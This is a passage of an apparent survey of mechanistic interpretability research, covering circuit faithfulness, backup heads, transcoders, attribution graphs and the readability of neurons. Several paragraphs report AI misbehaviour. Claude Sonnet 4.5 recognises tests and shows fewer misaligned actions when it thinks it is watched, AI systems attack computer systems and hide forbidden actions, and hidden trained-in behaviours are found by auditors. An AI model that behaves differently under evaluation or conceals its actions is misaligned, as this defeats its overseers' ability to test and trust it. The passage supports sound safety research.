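where $F$ is the average logit difference. There are too many sets to test, so the researchers tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets that they built up one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The random sets and whole classes gave small mismatches. The last method found a mismatch of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of the sets responsible mixed heads from several classes in no obvious pattern, so there was no simple repair.

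Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. Removing each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, once the researchers had removed a suitable set of other heads.

A simpler circuit shows that faithfulness alone proves little. It leaves out the backup heads, the negative heads and a few heads with less distinct roles.

| | 26 heads | 13 heads |
|---|---|---|
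| Gap to the whole model | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| Mismatch for random sets and whole classes | Small | Much larger |
| Worst mismatch found | 3.09 | Similarly large |

The smaller circuit comes closer to the whole model's performance, although it is the worse description of what the model does when parts fail.

Both circuits also leave the MLPs in place. Removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the behaviour. The 26 heads account for 1.1% of the model's pairs of heads and token positions, but this figure excludes the MLPs, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in the model's layers. The result supports the weak form of the premise, but the small subgraph operates inside an otherwise largely intact network.

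### Heads that take over after an ablation

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, though they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads had started to copy the right name, and the researchers added the eight strongest to the circuit as backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of these had behaved rather like name movers and the other four had done other things. One of the negative heads, 10.7, switched to supporting the right answer.

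This is a problem for the usual reasoning about ablations, which treats the drop in performance as the part's contribution. When other parts can react, what the researcher measures is

$$\text{drop} = \text{contribution} - \text{compensation}$$

If the name movers contribute 3 and the backups make up 2.8 when the name movers are removed, the drop is only 0.2, and the most important heads in the circuit look almost irrelevant. A search that removes one head at a time may also miss the backups, because they contribute little while the name movers work.

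Path patching avoids part of the problem by holding the other heads fixed so they can't compensate, which is how researchers found the name movers' direct effect. But it doesn't measure what happens when the other heads can respond to the change. The backups can mostly be ignored when explaining how GPT-2 produces "Mary" on an ordinary sentence, but they matter when trying to remove a behaviour, because it may come back through other heads.

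Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups developed during training because GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network. A model with backups would have made fewer mistakes when other parts were switched off.

### A replacement model with readable parts

Attention heads and MLPs each do many unrelated things, so researchers wanted circuits made of smaller parts. Sparse autoencoders provide features, but they only reconstruct activation vectors and do not show how an MLP turns one set of features into another.

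A transcoder is a wide layer, with few units active at a time, that learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on models with 120 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found the transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as sparse autoencoders.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a version called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

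$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ holds the feature strengths at layer $\ell'$. Ameisen and colleagues trained such transcoders on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features for Haiku.

Replacing all the MLP outputs with these reconstructions gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on easier tokens may be higher. Still, errors build up from layer to layer, and a replacement whose predictions differ this often is a poor substitute for the original.

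To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore build a *local* replacement model. They add back the transcoder's errors on that prompt and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original model. The local model's output matches the original's exactly, but only because the researchers added the errors back, so the match is not evidence that the features describe the mechanism.

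The gain is that every remaining connection between features is linear. If feature $s$ has strength $a_s$ and a connection of weight $w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, it contributes

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

to the input of $t$, and the contributions add up to the whole input. Drawing the features as nodes and the contributions as arrows gives an attribution graph, which also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the possible outputs and the reconstruction errors.

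The graph for even a short prompt can contain millions of arrows. An automatic procedure typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour, but often leaves hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. Researchers then group similar features by hand, because no automatic method worked well enough. The simplified diagrams that readers see therefore depend partly on judgement.

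### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

The best-known graph comes from the prompt "calc: 36+59=". Haiku computes the last digit and the approximate size of the answer in parallel. On one path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for sums ending in 5. On the other, features for numbers near 36 and near 59 lead to a sum of about 92. Together, these results give 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5. In the full graph, the path for size splits into a rough estimate and a more precise one.

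The step with the combination of 6 and 9 may look unnecessary, since a feature could respond directly to sums ending in 5. But Ameisen and colleagues show that no feature can do this in one step. A feature's input is one number that depends on the first addend plus another that depends on the second. Write this as $g(x) + h(y)$. Then

$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

A feature that adds one weight for each digit, and is active when the total is positive, cannot detect only the pairs that sum to 5. It has to be active on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both of those totals must be positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four weights, so at least one of them must be positive too. The feature is then also active on a pair that doesn't sum to 5. The network therefore needs an intermediate layer of features that work like entries in a lookup table.

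To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of features in Haiku itself. Reversing the features for the digit 6 disrupted the path for the last digit but left the path for size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, whose last digit would fit 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for the digit 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such numbers. The separation of the two paths is better supported than the rest of the account.

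It also fits work on Llama-3.1-8B. Feucht and colleagues found circles in that model's addition neurons, including one with period 10, on which a number's position is determined by its last digit.

### What frozen attention hides

Attribution graphs show what attention heads copy but not why they attend where they do. For example, the 18-layer model, which is smaller than Haiku, completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", yet the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where attention heads attend, which the method can't show. Their interventions also hold attention fixed, so they can't detect this effect either.

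This limitation would be serious for the circuit in GPT-2 small, because its S-inhibition heads act by changing where the name movers attend. An attribution graph could show the model copying "Mary" but not why it copies "Mary" rather than "John". By contrast, Wang and colleagues explain the attention heads but not the MLPs. Researchers cannot simply combine the two kinds of account, because the accounts describe different models and use different units.

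### How often the graphs help

Published graphs are mostly successes. Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a summary on a personal wiki, reports that graphs give satisfying insight for only about 25% of prompts and are hard to read when a feature's role is to prevent an output. That success rate still makes the method useful for exploration. But if graphs fail more often on complicated behaviour, the successes are weak evidence about how much of the model breaks down into readable circuits.

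Other groups have rebuilt the method. Neuronpedia, an open platform for interpretability tools, describes a publicly available library that covers Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. This shows that outsiders can run the procedure, though it doesn't confirm the findings.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* comes closer to a real check because it uses a task with a known circuit. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small has to complete the second year so that it is later than the first. In 2023, Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien had found MLP neurons that, for any starting year, promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features, and the resulting replacement model matched GPT-2's predictions on 59% of tokens.

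The transcoder found relevant features, but their roles differ from those of the neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" promotes large numbers, especially those above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after a war that began in 1790. Another feature is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes years from about 10 to 30. Goodfire selected the features on a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined many prompts, which may explain part of the difference. The neuron circuit and the transcoder circuit may also both be workable descriptions of the same computation, or one of them may be wrong.

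### Shortcuts through a cross-layer transcoder

A cross-layer feature can skip steps that the model takes, because it can write to many later layers. Suppose a model detects in layer 1 that two words form a name, then uses this in layer 2 to detect that the text is about sport. A faithful transcoder would have a feature for each step. But a single feature that reads the two words in layer 1 can write both results. This shortcut uses one active feature instead of two, so the penalty on active features favours it.

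*Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a short research project, describes a toy model whose true circuit the researchers knew. The cross-layer transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same outputs. The project also reports preliminary evidence from real language models, in which cross-layer and single-layer transcoders sometimes implied sharply different circuits for the same behaviour.

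Ameisen and colleagues count the simpler circuits as an advantage of the cross-layer design, but acknowledge that the replacement model may use different mechanisms from the original model. They rely on interventions to detect such differences, and describe the results as generally consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. An intervention can expose a shortcut if it targets the middle step. In the example, erasing the detected name after layer 1 would stop the original model from detecting sport but would not affect the shortcut. Changing the two original words would not expose the shortcut, because the result would be the same with or without it.

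### Many explanations of one small network

Even without a transcoder, the evidence may fit more than one circuit. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple true-or-false functions, using networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour equally well, a single circuit had several possible interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal tests.

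A made-up network for "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1" shows how this can happen. It has four hidden units, and its output is

$$\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b) + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)\big]$$

with the answer "yes" above 0.25. Either bracket is enough to get all four inputs right. The first finds the difference between the inputs, while the second counts the ones and subtracts two if there are two. A researcher who looks for the smallest faithful circuit could report either. The second bracket also has two readings, since one could describe it as "at least one, but not both" instead of as counting.

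Requiring completeness would solve half of this problem. Either bracket alone fails the requirement, because the whole network still works without that bracket, so the researcher would have to report both. The requirement doesn't help the researcher choose between "counting" and "at least one, but not both", because both descriptions predict the same output for every possible input.

Larger tasks may allow fewer explanations, since each must fit many more inputs, but larger networks also contain many more candidate subgraphs. Researchers can narrow the choice by testing interventions for which the explanations predict different results, as Stander and colleagues did when they found cosets where Chughtai and colleagues had found matrices. If two explanations agree on every intervention of interest, it may not matter which is right. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may be good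 enough if it supports prediction and control. That standard is too weak for someone who has to show that a model has no second route to a dangerous behaviour.

### Maps that do the computing themselves

Researchers often use *causal abstraction* to test whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. They map each variable in the algorithm to some part of the network's activations, copy that part from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as it would if the variable had changed. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025) proved that if the map can be any nonlinear function, almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm.

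Two bits are enough to see why. Suppose a layer merely holds copies of $a$ and $b$, and a later layer checks whether they differ. Someone claims that the earlier layer has already computed $d$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. The map

$$(a, b) \;\mapsto\; (d, a)$$

loses nothing, since $a$ and $d$ together determine $b$. Take the input $(0,1)$, for which $d = 1$, and replace $d$ with its value for $(1,1)$, which is 0. Keeping $a = 0$ and converting back gives $(0,0)$. The later layer reports that the bits are the same, as the claim predicts. The test succeeds for every pair of inputs, although the layer has not compared anything. The comparison is in the map.

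Sutter and colleagues also ran the test on language models with random weights, which can't do the task with Mary and John. Their nonlinear maps still matched these models perfectly to an algorithm for the task.

Most researchers use only linear maps, which can do less of the computing. This rules out the map above, because no weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ equals $d$. The safeguard is incomplete, because the difference $a - b$ is a weighted sum and is zero exactly when the bits are the same. Swapping it while keeping $a + b$ fixed can still make the later layer respond as the claim predicts. A successful linear test also supports the circuit only if the network stores the relevant variables linearly, so the evidence for circuits depends on the claim that features are directions. A network that uses size to store a sequence, like the small recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues, could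 fail a linear test even when the proposed algorithm is correct.

The theorem also applies only to tests in which the researcher can choose or train the map. Wang and colleagues patched whole attention heads as they found them, so they had no map to adjust. They also checked the heads' roles against their weights and against new sentences. For methods that do train a map, a random network is a useful control. If the method also finds the algorithm in the random network, its success on the trained network is not evidence of a circuit.

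### Two laboratories change their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress on concrete tasks. Several people who signed the post had done much of the work on circuits and features, including Neel Nanda, Josh Engels, Bilal Chughtai and Arthur Conmy, a co-author of the GPT-2 small paper.

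One reason is that models now show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising that they are being tested. The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, both its own and other people's. The obstacles it lists include superposition across layers, persistent errors in feature dictionaries, the complexity of models that use tools over many steps, and self-repair, as seen in the backup heads.

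In the post's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness from its activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and had no circuit to explain it. The example is evidence that directions are useful, and it suggests that some safety work can be done without circuits.

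The team does not say that complete reverse-engineering is impossible. It calls the project "one bet among several" and writes that others need not stop. The team's disappointment is still evidence, since these researchers wanted the project to succeed and knew the methods well. It is evidence mainly against the hope that current methods will soon explain a whole large model, and much weaker evidence against the claim that some behaviours have small circuits. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* thought the failure had been entirely foreseeable, while another worried that researchers who must justify their work by its near-term impact will miss the deeper discoveries.

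Anthropic's team reported a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding models by breaking them into interpretable components. In the year before the update, it shifted towards research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards describing what models do at other levels of abstraction.

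Lindsey's first reasons are about urgency. Developers need to understand misaligned behaviour as it happens. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less and inspecting their activations becomes more important. Claude and other systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and someone has to find out why. A team doing such investigations would have reason to use quicker methods even if every behaviour of the model had a neat circuit.

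## Whether ordinary training leaves legible parts

Researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they think a language model's own neurons can't be interpreted. Cammarata disputes that belief in his essay on clean networks, and in November 2026 he and his colleagues at Goodfire published measurements supporting his view. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model from Alibaba trained in the ordinary way, with no special effort to make it interpretable.

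Researchers looked for three kinds of failure. Single neurons might rarely do an identifiable job on their own, each neuron might respond strongly to too wide a mix of inputs, or any description of a neuron might be too vague to predict when it fires.

### A neuron with a gate

The neurons in Qwen and most other recent language models are more complicated than a weighted sum followed by ReLU. Each takes two weighted sums of the residual stream vector $h$ and multiplies them after passing one through a nonlinear function:

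$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot h)\,(w_{\text{up}}\cdot h), \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU is a smooth variant of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero, so the first sum acts as a gate.

| Gate sum | Up sum | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.72 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.28 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.28 |

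When the gate is open, the second sum determines the sign and much of the size of the activation $a$. The neuron adds $a\,d$ to the stream, where $d$ is its fixed output vector. Strongly positive and strongly negative activations therefore push the stream in opposite directions, and researchers often describe these two "poles" separately. The neuron that adds "John" in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct does so when its activation is negative.

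Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is also a mixture of experts. Each of its MLP layers contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. An additional shared expert processes every token.

### Removing nine-tenths of the activations

Tigges and colleagues first tested how many activations the model needs. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. If the loss started at 2, that increase would lower the typical probability of the right next token by about 6%.

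The test compares results with those of the intact model, so it rules out that weak activations together contribute much to the model's performance on ordinary text. They could still matter for something rare, because a skill the model needs on one token in ten thousand hardly affects the average loss. Tigges and colleagues also describe restoring the model's reasoning with "double-negative" activations, like the one in the table's last row, so some reasoning apparently depends on activations that a size cutoff removes.

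The percentage also depends on which neurons one counts. The pseudonymous research group inneratom-ai (2026) points out in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Goodfire left the shared expert untouched. With the shared expert's neurons included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

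The group then applied that limit to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed more neurons, but these were a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
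| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

When explaining a prediction, the number of neurons matters more than the share, because nobody could read 286,000 descriptions for each token, even if every one of those neurons had a clear function. But a particular behaviour may need far fewer. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those made from sparse-autoencoder features. About a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects.

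inneratom-ai also found a possible problem with measuring neurons inside experts. In two mixture-of-experts models, an expert's neurons looked very selective, firing strongly on only a few distinct tokens. But the router had already sorted the tokens, and sorting them with a standard clustering method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent order in those models therefore comes from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, so the result may not apply there.

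### Grouping a neuron's activations by what they do

Sparse neurons could still be unintelligible. Researchers have usually judged a neuron by looking for a common theme in the texts that activate it. Tigges and colleagues instead traced which earlier neurons caused a given activation and which later neurons used it. They clustered activations with similar patterns of connections and called each cluster a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect, and the rest had a few.

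The "John" neuron shows why the two methods can give different answers. A password cracker and a Gospel have little in common, so anyone comparing the texts would call the neuron polysemantic. But if later parts of the model use the added "John" the same way in both cases, the neuron has one function.

This is a reasonable way to study computation, but it is a looser standard, because a neuron that responds to two unrelated things counts as having one function if later neurons treat both alike. The number of modes also depends on how similar two patterns must be for the clustering method to group them. Tigges and colleagues therefore include a baseline of random directions. If activations along random directions also fell into one or two modes, the result would reflect the method rather than the neurons. Even if neurons have fewer modes than random directions, that wouldn't show they are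 the best parts to use, because learned directions such as dictionary features might have fewer still.

Some neurons respond to more than one concept. One responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. The connection could be that "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", much as "diy" connects "iy" to "do it yourself" in Cammarata's theory of recursive generalization. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic".

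### Predicting a neuron from its description

For the third test, AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it. A second model then used only that description to decide whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The second model was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.

Random text is an easy comparison because it rarely mentions Colorado, so "responds to Colorado", "responds to western US states" and "responds to American geography" might all get high scores for the same neuron. The test rules out descriptions that have nothing to do with the neuron, but not ones that are too broad or that leave out a rare kind of input that also activates it. Passages about Utah or Kansas would be a harder comparison for the Colorado neuron.

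High accuracy on a balanced test can also overstate how reliable the judge's flags are on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it does and 5% of those where it doesn't. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so the neuron would fire strongly in fewer than one in fifty of the flagged passages.

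The simulation test is more demanding because it requires the strength of the activation at each token. The researchers ablated a neuron, which harmed the model's predictions, and then filled in activations that a model had guessed from the description. They scored the result against a ceiling on how much of the damage could be restored:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{simulated}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}$$

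where each $L$ is the loss under that condition. The guesses recovered 73%. To see what the ceiling does to this figure, suppose the loss is 2.00 for the intact model, 2.10 after ablation and 2.02 at the ceiling. Recovering 73% of the restorable 0.08 brings the loss down to about 2.04, which undoes only 58% of the total damage. How impressive the figure is also depends on how much a cruder guess would recover, such as inserting the neuron's average strong activation wherever it fires.

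The test covers strong positive activations (above the 97th percentile) and strong negative ones (below the 3rd), which the researchers consider the interpretable range. These activations also have most of the downstream influence, so it makes sense to start with them, but the description may provide little information about the rest.

Finally, a model used the descriptions to write new texts, which made the neurons fire more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. A badly wrong description would be unlikely to lead to such texts. But this method, like feature visualisation in InceptionV1, finds what excites a neuron most and can miss its other functions.

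All of these description tests would be more informative if they used a network with random weights as a control, as Heap and colleagues did for sparse autoencoders. If descriptions of that network's neurons scored nearly as high as descriptions of a trained network's, a good score would be weak evidence about what training had done.

### From 1.7% to about 90%

An OpenAI project that Cammarata started produced a much less encouraging result in 2023. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues gave GPT-4 texts that activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and had it explain what the neuron responded to. GPT-4 then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of other texts, and the score was roughly the correlation between the predicted and real activations. On the more generous of their measures, which included the texts that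 activated the neuron most, about 1.7% of 307,200 neurons scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining half of the variance.

Cammarata's preliminary audit of another model, Qwen3-32B, gives very different numbers. He estimates that about 90% of the poles do a single main job, often along with a few smaller, similar ones. Roughly 7% do two connected jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

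These percentages can't show how much neurons have improved, because the models, the explanation methods and the scoring all changed between the two studies. GPT-2 XL uses an older type of neuron without gates and had much less training than Qwen3-32B. The 2023 explanations were based on a handful of excerpts, whereas today's agents can form a hypothesis, run an experiment and try again. Under the 2023 scoring, an explanation that was right about strong activations could still fail if it mispredicted weaker ones. Running today's agents on GPT-2 XL and scoring Qwen's neurons the old way would show how much of the difference comes from the tools and how much from the neurons.

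Cammarata warns that his figures are rough. They depend on the layer, on what counts as one thing, and especially on the cutoff below which weak activations are ignored. For example, one neuron that responds to Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him. Another responds to the *Titanic* and, more weakly, to other voyages and to steam engines.

The audit can also make neurons look more arbitrary than they are. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions because the tool used only the preceding text, and so missed that the next word in many of those cases was "boat". When Cammarata examined smaller samples closely and considered only strong activations, about 97% of the neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. But Cammarata has a theory that predicts hidden connections, so a blind test would be more convincing. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the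 90% figure.

### Readable neurons and an understood model

Cammarata's essay drew extravagant praise and sharp criticism in October 2026, before the companion paper with the main measurements came out. A news digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), collects several reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which looks for formal explanations of what networks do, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. He thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

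Potts's first objection is weaker now because the companion paper contains experiments that could have failed. Hilton's objection is largely unaffected, because his figure of 0.01% and Cammarata's of 90% can both be about right. Someone could know what nearly every neuron responds to and still be unable to explain how a model writes a proof or comes to deceive a user.

The gap could be large, because the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs on a token form about 41 billion pairs. Most of those pairs presumably don't matter, but nobody has a list of the ones that do. According to the same news digest, Cammarata acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and that what he announced is not a full solution.

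The 2 to 4% of neurons that nobody understands could also be an obstacle out of proportion to their number. A circuit of a hundred typical neurons would contain two to four of them. If they come at the step a researcher most needs to explain, descriptions of the other neurons may not help much.

Turner and colleagues go further and reject the assumption that neurons are readable, since they regard neurons as polysemantic. But their argument about interference would apply even if every neuron were readable. The weights could still appear to connect two neurons in a way the model never uses, and clear descriptions of both neurons would not reveal that the connection is unused.

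Some newer evidence suggests that neurons are easier to connect than critics fear. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They also found that making the model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable.

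Researchers can use neurons without fully understanding the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) selected neurons using their descriptions and outputs, without training a detector. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that someone had trained into a model, a task closer to safety researchers' concerns.

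testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but recalls why many people wanted interpretability in the first place. They hoped to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had tested. A description that predicts a neuron on a large sample of ordinary text may fail in exactly those situations, and an average over ordinary text would not reveal it.

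### Splitting the weights instead

Another group at Goodfire doesn't start from neurons at all. Bushnaq and colleagues split a model's weight matrices into simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes along another:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Component $c$ measures how strongly its input points along $v_c$ and adds that amount of $u_c$ to the output. The components should add up to the model's weights, whereas a sparse autoencoder describes activations and leaves an error that researchers have to account for separately.

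There are infinitely many ways to split any matrix like this, so the method needs a criterion for choosing one. Take a layer that copies two numbers unchanged. It can be split into one component for each number, or into one component that reads their sum and another that reads their difference. If only one of the numbers is non-zero on any given input, the first split needs one component per input and the second needs both. The method selects the first because it needs fewer components at a time.

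*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025), an earlier version of this approach, turns the preference into a training procedure. For each input $x$, a small network gives every component an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1. The procedure then multiplies each component by

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with importance 1 stays as it is, while one with importance 0 can end up anywhere between absent and complete. Training penalises importance but also requires the model's output to stay the same. A component can therefore count as unimportant only if weakening it by any amount does no harm. This is stricter than removing it once, because two components might cancel each other when both are absent but cause an error when only one is.

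VPD, the group's more recent method, found fewer active components in the MLPs than there are neurons, which Linsefors takes as evidence against superposition there. This doesn't imply that each neuron has one job. If two neurons always read the same direction and act together, one component can describe both:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}v^\top$$

A component could also spread over hundreds of neurons that each take part in many other components, so the count would be low even though individual neurons were hard to read. Comparing the components with Tigges and colleagues' descriptions for the same model would be more informative than comparing totals. If components mostly coincided with single neurons or small groups of similar ones, two quite different methods would have identified the same parts.

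### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune, Lehman and Stanley, 2025) compares a network trained by gradient descent with one that people bred. The bred network came from Picbreeder, a website that showed visitors images, each drawn by a small network. Visitors chose the images they liked, and the site made new networks by randomly changing the ones that drew them. Over many generations this produced a network that drew a skull, although nobody had set out to make a skull.

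These networks take the coordinates of a pixel and output its colour, so running one on every pixel draws the whole picture. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, which researchers can display as an image. This image shows how the neuron responds to every input, so researchers don't have to choose a sample.

Kumar and colleagues converted the evolved skull network into a standard layered form and used gradient descent to train another network of the same form to draw the same image. The two outputs looked the same, but the evolved network's hidden neurons showed recognisable stages in building a symmetrical face, while the trained network's looked like irregular patchworks.

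The researchers then ran *weight sweeps*, varying one weight over a range while keeping the others fixed and redrawing the image each time. In the evolved network, changing one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and changing another made an eye wink, while the rest of the face stayed largely intact. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the image in ways that didn't correspond to any part of a face.

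They call the second kind of organisation a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured if the network handles one thing in several unconnected places, and entangled if things that ought to be separate affect each other. For a simple case of fracture, let $e(u, y)$ draw an eye centred at $u = 0$. Two formulas then draw the same pair of eyes:

$$e(|x| - 0.4,\; y) \qquad\text{or}\qquad e(x-0.4,\; y) + e(-x-0.4,\; y)$$

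The first formula uses the symmetry of a face, so changing its 0.4 to 0.5 moves both eyes outwards. The second draws each eye separately, so changing one of its numbers moves only one eye. Nobody could tell from the finished picture which formula drew it.

This comparison clearly shows that a network can produce good outputs without being orderly inside. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent causes the disorder, because the two networks differ in more than how their weights were adjusted. Picbreeder's visitors could continue only from images they liked, so a network in which most changes ruined the picture would have had few attractive descendants. This selection may have favoured networks in which changing a single weight had a useful effect. The other network was trained by gradient descent from random weights to match one fixed image, without that selection pressure.

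A network that draws only one picture also gains little from reusing what it has learned, but a language model has to handle widely varied text with the same weights. Gradient descent can find orderly solutions when the task favors them. Networks trained on modular addition, for example, learned a single method that works for every pair of numbers, probably with help from weight decay. Kumar and colleagues hypothesize that large models are fractured, but the network that draws a skull isn't enough evidence to establish this.

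Their result is also easier to reconcile with Goodfire's than it first appears. In the second formula, one term draws the left eye and the other draws the right. Someone who described the terms one at a time would call the system legible, but no term represents "the eyes", and nothing connects the two. Shone and Dunlap's finding about facts is similar, in that the neurons involved are readable but changing a fact usually means changing many of them. Researchers could test this directly with a version of the weight sweep for language models, changing one weight and checking whether the model's behaviour changes in a single, describable way across many prompts.

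### Training for few connections

If ordinary training doesn't produce neat circuits, researchers can change the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights in each matrix to zero, keeping only the largest. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was non-zero. Barez and colleagues class this as interpretability by design, since researchers make a readable model instead of analysing a finished one.

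Most neurons in such a model connect to only a few others. The constraint also gives the residual stream's coordinates a special status that they mostly lack in an ordinary transformer, because rotating a sparse matrix generally fills in its zeros. Gao and colleagues found that single coordinates often represented natural concepts.

Researchers gave sparse and ordinary models simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string so that it matches the opening one. To find the circuit for a task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could still do it when every other part was fixed at its average activation. When the two kinds of model predicted code equally well, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

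The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to follow in full. One MLP neuron detects that a token is a quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts. Removing these parts breaks the behaviour, and the rest of the network is not needed for it.

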